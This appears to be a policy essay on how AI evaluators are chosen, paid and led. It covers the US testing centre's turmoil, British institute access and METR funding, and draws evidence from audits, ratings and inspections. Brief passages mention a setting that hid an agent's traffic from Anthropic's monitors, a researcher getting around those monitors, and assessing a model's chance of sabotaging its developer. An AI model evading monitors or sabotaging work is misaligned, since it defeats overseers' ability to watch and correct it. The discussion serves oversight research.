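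Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes no reason for his departure but reports an official's account that the appointment was interim from the start. Arvind Raman, who directs the centre's parent institute, became acting director while he looked for a permanent replacement. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

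In May, White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, although it continued testing models internally. Its earlier publications included technical assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described them as stopped.

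The turnover of directors probably didn't cause the silence. The instruction came from officials above the centre, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and Fall was in post when it arrived. A permanent director with a reputation to protect might have resisted, but one whose predecessor had lasted four days had good reason not to. It isn't known whether the centre became worse at finding problems. If it remained as likely to detect a serious flaw as it was before June, its evaluations were still as useful to the officials who read them, but no longer of any use to everyone else.

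The White House has since tightened its control over the centre. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

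Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. It could also use them against a company it dislikes. In June the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models on national security grounds, then lifted the ban nearly three weeks later. The government may have been right about the risk, but a department in dispute with a developer may not judge its models neutrally. A politically controlled evaluator could be too lenient or too harsh, depending on the company, whereas a private one that depends on fees is likely to be too lenient.

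The other side has a reasonable case. Test results can only affect policy if people in power read them, and a small unit in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore. In July, for example, the White House left the centre out of a new programme to coordinate reports of software flaws. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and supporters told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Security officials have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, because a report on how a model finds software flaws may help attackers, but that would justify redacting a report, as Illinois allows for its audits, and not a general halt.

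Developers have been among the centre's defenders. OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A law could also require the centre to publish within a set time and give its director a fixed term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has instead proposed an independent, industry-led body modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers. The White House would have less control over such a body than over the centre, but the companies it evaluated would have more.

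### Britain's access and the US government

The British institute has been more stable. Henry de Zoete was its director by September 2026 and shared the post with Nate Burnikell by the end of November, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). On 23 September the government made Jade Leung, who had once worked at OpenAI, the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Ministers therefore influence the British institute's leadership too, but the institute kept publishing through 2026. It released its results on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model in April, and it later compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models.

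The threat to the institute's work came from Washington. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute early access, although it had given access to similar bodies in the United States. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

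Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy evidently allowed some British tests, perhaps after American ones.

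The block lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models and was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

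When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long this would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit carried the interview in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

The block reportedly happened because two American companies did not feel free to share their models, not because the institute lacked skill or money. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by releasing the model elsewhere first. Only the United States can compel most of the leading developers directly, and its own institute has stopped publishing.

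### Outsiders who choose their own targets

Some evaluators work without an invitation from a developer or a government. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues distinguish auditors who work for a company, as employees or contractors, from third parties who have no contract with it. Third parties include journalists, academics and campaign groups. They can examine products that the company would not have submitted for evaluation, ask questions that it would not have paid for, and publish without its permission.

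In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies named in the first study had since released much more accurate versions. Amazon's system, which the first study hadn't examined, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that publicity from evaluators the companies hadn't hired led them to reduce these errors, though it wasn't an experiment.

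Raji and colleagues think outside auditors need more than goodwill. Drawing on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, they recommend a national incident reporting system, so that auditors know where to look, and an oversight board that could accredit auditors and help them get access. They also want companies to be required to respond to auditors' findings. They conclude that without such institutions, more auditing is unlikely to make companies accountable.

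A company can also retaliate. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) describes the same danger for people who test AI models. Terms of service typically forbid users to bypass safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do. Researchers therefore risk losing their accounts or being sued, and some avoid the work or keep quiet about their results. Several developers run access programmes for researchers, but these again let the developer choose its evaluators.

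Longpre and colleagues propose that developers commit to a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly, and a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people whose accounts the developer had closed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, adds a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every developer whose system may share the flaw.

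The benefit could be large because outsiders are numerous. If each of 50 independent researchers has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If fear of a ban drives away 40 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figures would be lower because researchers tend to try similar things, but scaring people away would still reduce the chance substantially.

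None of this helps detect a flaw that is invisible from outside. A million users of Claude could not have discovered that changing one setting hid an agent's traffic from Anthropic's monitors. The move from chatbots to agents also makes internal records more important. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who can see every step would notice the mistake.

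### METR's money and its ties

METR tries to get an insider's access to AI developers while staying financially independent of them. It refuses payment from developers for its evaluations and, according to AFP, takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it announced funding commitments of about $71 million, roughly seven times the US centre's annual budget but only about 7% of what Anthropic expects to invest over five years under its agreement with Accenture.

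Taking no payment from developers removes an evaluator's most direct reason to please them. METR can publish a harsh report and still pay its staff. But it still needs developers to give it access, and its donors presumably support it partly because that access lets it see things others can't. Kalkar and colleagues note more generally that developers control the terms whether they pay evaluators or merely invite them. Free access and usage credits are also worth something to evaluators, even if they never appear as income.

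David Sacks objects that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's policy, as AFP reports it, covers companies and their executives, which doesn't obviously exclude a donor who owns shares in a developer. Such a donor could gain if METR reassured the public about that developer or alarmed it about a competitor. METR could address this part of the objection by publishing its donors' known holdings in AI companies and declining money from those with large ones. It would lose some support by doing so, because many people with the money and interest to fund AI evaluation made their fortunes in technology.

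Sacks has interests of his own as a technology investor, and he warned the administration that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. According to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), he now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, which Trump has commissioned to report on AI's risks. His position suggests that government advisers on evaluation should disclose their interests, as evaluators should, though it doesn't make his objection wrong.

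### A shared outlook

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, raised a concern about the social ties and common outlook that evaluators share with developers' staff. A list of donors wouldn't settle this concern. Even without a financial reason, an evaluator might give a developer the benefit of the doubt because it trusts the people there and finds their reasoning natural.

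A shared outlook wouldn't necessarily make evaluators lenient. Someone who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe may examine a developer's precautions against one more severely than a consultant who has never thought about it. METR's researcher, for example, found a way around Anthropic's monitors. The greater danger is probably that a shared outlook narrows the questions evaluators ask. If evaluators and developers both think mainly about bioweapons and runaway agents, neither may check whether a model discriminates against job applicants, and no one will examine the assumptions they share. Kalkar and colleagues call this ideological capture and would have lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks need independent checks.

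Public institutes have this problem too, because they recruit from the same small pool. The British institute employs people from OpenAI and Google. By contrast, after the US government removed Burns, his two successors at the centre came from science administration and a university engineering school. They were less socially connected to the developers, but neither had made a career of testing AI models.

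Nobody has measured how much a shared outlook changes what evaluators find. A funder could investigate this by giving the same records to two teams, one from the AI safety community and one from a field such as consumer protection or aviation safety, and comparing the problems they report. Donors are well suited to fund this because a developer has little reason to buy a second opinion from people who disagree with the first. The developer would still have to give both teams access.

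## Whether being chosen and paid by the assessed company changes the findings

Decades of research generally support the view that working for an interested party changes assessors' findings. Most of this research comes from accounting, credit rating, pollution control and the courts. However, some studies found no effect, and few separate the effect of choosing the assessor from the effect of paying them.

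### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays an audit firm that the state has certified. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the factory and the state regulator. This is a form of licensing, with safeguards that look strict on paper. For instance, a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

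Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared this system with a reformed one. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept it.
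2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, not from the factory.
3. Engineering colleges carried out unannounced back-checks, in which they repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups, as the table shows.

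| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, back-checks | Reformed system, auditors | Reformed system, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles: just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants: at or under the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just under the limit, where a false figure is unlikely to attract attention. 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the back-checks. If the factories had really been aiming for the range just under the limit, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

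Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. These figures also give a rough estimate of audit quality in DeAngelo's sense, the chance that an auditor both finds and reports a problem. Under the old system, 44% of the back-checks were over the limit but only about 16% of the auditors' readings were, so auditors disclosed roughly 35% of violations (0.155 ÷ 0.443). Under the reformed system they disclosed roughly 86% (0.331 ÷ 0.385). This assumes auditors didn't report violations that weren't there.

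The improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the reformed system. Some firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories in the reformed system. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the back-checks, which are available for far fewer readings, the improvement was similar in size to the other estimates but could have been due to chance.

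Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened or ordered a shutdown in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Part of the estimated reduction also reflects a few very dirty factories in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

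### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they were paid and who checked their work, all at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the factories. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they also thought the changes depended on each other. If nobody checked their work, better-paid auditors could take the extra money without doing better work. A reputation for leniency would still benefit auditors who faced checks but needed factories to hire them.

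Low fees could explain many of the missed violations. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the samples, so they failed to detect violations, rather than detecting them and leaving them out of the report. A higher fee might have fixed this even if the factories had still chosen their auditors. But the fee was probably so low because the factories were choosing, since a factory that wants only a clean report has no reason to pay for measurements.

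The accuracy bonus provides some separate evidence. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Apparently, auditors had still been understating pollution after a year in which the factories neither chose nor paid them. All the reformed factories moved to the bonus at once, so the bonus wasn't tested in a randomised comparison, and something else could have changed at the same time.

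Tentative evidence also suggests that checking helps when the company still chooses its auditor. Audit firms became more accurate at factories under the old system if one of their clients had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check those factories too. The experiment lasted two years, so it couldn't rule out that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

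### Experts told which side had hired them

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their figures were false. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, looked for bias among professionals with no such obvious intention to deceive. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests that courts use to judge how dangerous a sex offender is, on the condition that they return to score case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 US states signed up and 108 returned about three weeks later.

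A retired lawyer then spent about 15 minutes with each of them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, he told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, made remarks favouring the side he named, and hinted at more paid work. Both groups scored the same offenders for the same fee, and only four participants guessed that the case was invented.

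One of the tests was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits with a maximum score of 40. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average. The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two were on opposite sides of a trial. In 29% of pairs the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, which ordinary disagreement should produce less than 3% of the time. The effect was smaller on the other test, the Static-99R, which Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* describes as more structured and less reliant on subjective judgement. The experts' experience and their attitudes towards sex offenders didn't predict the differences.

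The researchers assigned the sides at random, which avoids a problem with evidence from real trials. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that court records can show that experts are partial but not why. Lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them, or experts may come to agree after a lawyer hires them. Murrie and colleagues measured only the second effect. A party that chooses its own expert could benefit from both, so their experiment may understate the advantage of choosing. They also had no group working for a neutral party, so their results don't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

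Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people in Germany with some knowledge of the field to judge whether a child's statement about sexual abuse was credible. Each was given a hypothetical role working for the defence, the court or a lawyer supporting the prosecution. Credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the statement than those on the prosecution side did. Using a structured method to compare all the evidence with several competing explanations didn't reduce this difference. More than half of the participants were students, and the study took place online, so participants may have felt less attached to their side than experts who had met a lawyer.

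### Bias without intent

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that deliberate corruption among auditors is probably rare and unconscious bias much more common. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, usually without noticing. For instance, when Murrie and colleagues showed participants how their scores compared with other people's, the participants still thought someone else was biased. Public-sector participants suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

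An auditor's task may make this bias worse, because auditors mostly approve or reject accounts the client has prepared. Experiments have found that people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. Bias can also grow over time. Moore and colleagues give the example of an auditor who accepts a doubtful accounting practice one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. By the fourth year the auditor may be helping the client hide what they have both done.

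Paying people to be accurate may not solve the problem. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), participants' links to an interested party influenced their private judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public and private judgements were similar, which suggests they believed what they said. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat may have worked better because many auditors there could become more accurate just by taking the samples and reporting the results.

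If bias is mostly unconscious, penalties for lying will miss most of it. Requiring auditors to disclose conflicts of interest may not help much either. Moore and colleagues cite research in which advisers were sometimes more willing to give biased advice when the recipient knew about the conflict. They would instead have each client hire an audit firm for a fixed term, with no power to dismiss it, and then switch to a different firm. The auditor would sell the client no other services, its staff couldn't take jobs there, and it would make its own assessments as well as check the client's. They also discuss having companies insure themselves against inaccurate accounts. The insurer would hire the auditor and would lose money if the auditor missed a serious problem.

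In 2006 the case for such reforms rested largely on psychology. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse. Their critic Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The Gujarat experiment later provided much more direct evidence, though it tested a package of reforms in a different kind of audit.

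### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors, and rose to the same level after it began charging issuers in 1974. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. If S&P had relaxed its standards for an unrelated reason, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

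Higher ratings, however, aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies that charged issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. A likely reason is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to private information. Some of the higher ratings may have reflected favorable information that outsiders didn't have.

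Both studies could be right, since the same contract can make an agency better informed and more reluctant to offend the issuer. AI developers could similarly argue that they should choose their evaluators because they may show more to people they trust. But a law could require a developer to give access to an evaluator that someone else had chosen.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants shifted their ratings towards the interests of the paying investor. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might have noticed it. Moving payment from developers to insurers, donors or customers could therefore replace one bias with another. A pooled fund has an advantage if its administrator gains from neither a good nor a bad result.

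### Auditors chosen by Korea's regulator

In South Korea, the financial regulator can choose the auditor for a company it considers especially likely to manipulate its profits. The company must replace its auditor with the regulator's choice for a set period, typically one to three years, and still pays the fee. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) studies this rule, which provides evidence on changing who chooses the auditor without changing who pays.

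Kim and Yi measured discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments to profit that depend on managers' judgement. Unusually large upward adjustments may mean that managers are exaggerating profits. These accruals were lower at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their own. They were also lower than at companies that had changed auditors voluntarily, so Kim and Yi could largely rule out that simply having a new auditor explained the difference.

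Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013, *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*) studied the same system and did not find an improvement. They measured auditors' hours, how often auditors qualified their opinions, and the absolute size of discretionary accruals, whether upward or downward. The last measure might partly explain why their result differs from Kim and Yi's. Suppose a company's true profit is 100 and its managers want to report 110. If the auditor makes them report 90 instead, accruals fall, which Kim and Yi would count as an improvement. But the error is still 10, so Bae and colleagues' measure would show no change. Designated auditors may therefore have been stricter without making reported profits more accurate.

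*Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* examined more than 4,000 annual observations of Korean companies from 1994 to 2002. Investors responded more favourably to positive earnings if an assigned auditor had checked them, but reacted no differently to losses. They seem to have trusted assigned auditors more, at least when the news was good. This makes sense if people mainly worry that an auditor will let a company exaggerate its success. However, the study measures investors' beliefs, which could have been wrong.

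The regulator chose companies that it already suspected, so the companies and their managers were not typical. The managers may also have behaved better because they knew the regulator was watching. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concludes only that designation "may improve audit quality". The Korean results come closest here to testing the effect of choice alone, but they are much less clear than those from Gujarat, where the researchers also changed how auditors were paid and checked their work.

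### Fees, reputation and liability

Some evidence suggests that auditors can resist financial pressure. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors were less likely to issue going-concern warnings to clients that also paid them for other services such as consulting. They found no significant association with the fees for those services, the audit fee or the total fee, and the result held under several alternative methods. They attribute this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by protecting a client.

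This is good evidence against the idea that auditors will say whatever their largest clients want. But in Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found the opposite: auditors who earned more from non-audit services were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion to a company in distress. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* also notes that the usual measures of audit quality may lack the statistical power to detect an effect. If auditors issued going-concern opinions to 50% of distressed clients that pay low fees and 45% of those that pay high fees, a study with 500 companies in each group would miss the difference about two times in three.

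Studies of fees also address a narrower question than who should choose the evaluator. The companies that DeFond and colleagues studied hired and paid their own auditors. If this made all the auditors somewhat lenient, comparing those who earned more with those who earned less wouldn't reveal it. The result is more relevant to whether an evaluator should be allowed to sell other services to a developer, as Accenture does to Anthropic.

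Defenders of credit rating agencies make a similar argument about reputation. As *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises it, an agency depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it. But the same paper notes that several studies, including Jiang and colleagues', found that who pays affects ratings on average. There is some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, yet false reports were still common.

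Moore and colleagues give two reasons why reputation and liability may be weak protection. A lawsuit is uncertain and may come years later, while an angry client can leave now. The partner in charge also has different incentives from the firm. A large accounting firm can survive the loss of a client, but the partner's career may depend on keeping it. At Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, the firm's leaders overruled recommendations about the Enron account from an internal group responsible for professional standards.

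The Great American AI Act's protection from lawsuits would make liability even weaker for AI evaluators. It may encourage them to publish critical findings without fear that the developer will sue, but it would also remove much of the legal pressure that DeFond and colleagues think keeps auditors honest.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Evaluators of AI systems have a similar incentive to please the developers that choose them. The incentive may be stronger than in Gujarat, because an auditor there that lost one factory as a client could look for another among hundreds, while an evaluator that loses one of the four or five leading AI developers may lose much of its work.

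Refusing fees removes only some of this pressure. METR doesn't depend on payments from Anthropic, so the evidence from Gujarat and bond ratings applies to it less directly. The forensic experiment is more relevant, because both groups of experts received the same fee and a short meeting with a lawyer was enough to make their scores diverge. Embedded evaluators spend far longer with a developer's staff than those experts spent with the lawyer. But nobody asks them to help one side win a case, and their organisations tell them to be independent, so the effect could easily be smaller.

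The type of evaluation probably matters too. Moore and colleagues expect people to be too accommodating when they approve or reject someone else's conclusion, as an evaluator does when reviewing a developer's risk report. An evaluator that designs and runs its own test has to form a conclusion itself. If Moore and colleagues are right, the choice of evaluator matters more for reviews of risk reports than for many capability tests.

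The biggest difference is that pollution has a true value that a second person can measure. Particle levels in a chimney vary from day to day, but a college with the same equipment can take another reading and show that an auditor's figure is implausible. Some AI evaluations can be checked in the same way. A second team can run the same hacking test on the same version of a model, with the same tools and computing budget, and see whether it gets a similar score. It can also confirm that a given trick gets past a safeguard.

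A report of no problems is harder to check than a report of a flaw. If an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, anyone with access can try it. If it finds nothing, a second team that also finds nothing hasn't proved that the safeguard works, because both may have missed the same flaw. A biased evaluator would most likely err by reporting too few problems, either by stopping a search early or by deciding that an ambiguous result isn't worth reporting.

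Many of the most serious risks have no accepted measurement. To estimate the chance that a model will sabotage its developer's work next year, for example, evaluators have to weigh different kinds of evidence and make a judgement, which is more like scoring someone for psychopathy than sampling wastewater. In the forensic experiment, bias was greater on the test that required more judgement, so the choice of evaluator may matter most for these risks, where back-checks are least able to expose a bad evaluator.

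This also limits the use of accuracy bonuses. In Gujarat, the researchers could reward auditors for agreeing with the back-checks because the back-checks were close to the truth. If an AI evaluator's pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator about the risk of sabotage, its safest strategy would be to guess what the second evaluator would say. Planted faults would be a better standard because whoever planted them knows the right answer, but they show only how well an evaluator finds the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

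More accurate reports may also affect companies' behavior less in AI than they did in Gujarat. The dirtiest factories there reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a developer that received a more accurate report under it could lawfully carry on as before.

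## How much depends on the person who leads the evaluation

Most proposals for choosing evaluators cover which organisations qualify, who hires them and who pays. But if an organisation's staff differ widely in skill or strictness, an outsider can learn little about an evaluation from the organisation's name. Research on accountants and factory inspectors has found such differences, some large enough that an appointing body should want to know who will lead the work. The person leading an AI evaluation probably has even more room for judgement, because the field has few settled methods.

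### Differences between auditors

Large accounting firms try to make their auditors interchangeable by standardising procedures and centralising the main decisions about risk. In China, two auditors usually sign each report, so researchers can test how well this works. The senior auditor makes the important decisions and the junior one does most of the fieldwork. In *Do Individual Auditors Affect Audit Quality?*, Gul, Wu and Yang (2013) used these signatures to look for differences between individual auditors.

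Huang's *The Effect of Individual Auditors on Audit Quality* uses 14,802 annual observations of companies from 1998 to 2009, covering 878 auditors. Adding the auditors' identities to a statistical model improved its ability to explain differences in audit quality by 7% to 34%, depending on the measure. Aggressive auditors, who let clients report flattering figures, approved returns on assets up to 2.6 percentage points higher than conservative auditors did. For a company with assets of 1 billion yuan, that is up to 26 million yuan of extra reported profit.

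The traits behind these differences were not always the ones a CV would suggest. Partners were stricter than other auditors, and auditors who had worked at a large international firm tended to do better audits. But auditors with graduate degrees tended to be less strict. Members of the Communist Party did worse audits on average, perhaps because their connections protected them from penalties.

Firms don't assign clients at random, so some of the variation may come from the clients. A partner known to be flexible may attract companies that want flexibility. China also regulated auditors weakly in those years, but *The Effect of Auditor Style on Reporting Quality* (Porumb, de Jong and colleagues, 2021) found similar differences in Germany, where enforcement was stronger. Two partners sign each German audit report. One leads the audit, and the other reviews the lead partner's judgement but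 has little contact with the client. The lead partner affected audit quality even after allowing for differences between firms and local offices, while the reviewer mostly had no consistent effect. An AI evaluator's promise that a colleague will review the lead evaluator's work may therefore offer limited protection.

The rest of the team matters too. *The effect of individual auditor quality on audit outcomes* measured auditor quality by accounting firms' own ratings of their employees. Offices with highly rated senior managers and directors had fewer clients that later had to correct their published accounts. Going-concern warnings depended more on the quality of lower-ranking staff. Good teams had a much larger effect than good staff at any single level, so an appointing body that approved only the lead would miss much of what determines quality.

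### Training, experience and return visits in factory inspection

Brands that buy from factories abroad often pay inspectors to check for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 inspections that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared inspections of the same factory by different teams, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. They also accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one inspection to the next.

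An average inspection recorded 6.5 violations. The table shows how this number varied with the team and with who paid.

| Difference between inspections | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had inspected the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course | 0.14 more (2%) |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more (6%) |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
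| The factory or its agent paid instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |

Seven extra training courses were associated with about one more recorded violation, a larger difference than that associated with who paid. Experience mattered even more. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would record roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. Each additional year added less, and the gains would have stopped at around nine years. A graduate degree made no significant difference.

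These inspections had no back-checks like those in Gujarat, so a longer list of violations may not have been more accurate. A well-trained inspector may find more real problems or just be stricter about small ones. The researchers also didn't assign teams at random. However, the company said it chose inspectors mainly for their languages and availability, which makes it less likely that the best ones systematically went to the worst factories.

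Short and colleagues also interviewed managers who bought inspections. These managers chose the inspection company very carefully but mostly let it pick the inspectors. They could have influenced the choice of team, but very few tried. A board committee or public body that chose an AI evaluator by reputation alone would be making the same mistake.

### Compulsory rotation of lead partners

The lower count on return visits suggests that familiarity weakens scrutiny. Accounting regulators have long worried about this, and many require lead partners to hand over a client after a fixed term. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, lead partners on the audits of US listed companies have had to leave after five years and stay away for another five, though the audit firm can keep the client.

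Rotation brings in a partner who didn't approve last year's doubtful decisions and has no reason to defend them, but who also doesn't know where the client's accounts usually go wrong. Study results differ on which effect is larger.

The best evidence for rotation again comes from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a client's draft accounts. The corrections were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. If the two partners had merely disagreed, the new one should have reversed some of the old one's corrections, but ACCA's *Quality audit* (2018) reports no evidence of this. The increase before the handover suggests that partners take more care when they know someone else will soon see their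 work.

In the United States, by contrast, Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) found in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* that clients' financial reports were worse in the first two years under a new partner than in the last two under the old one.

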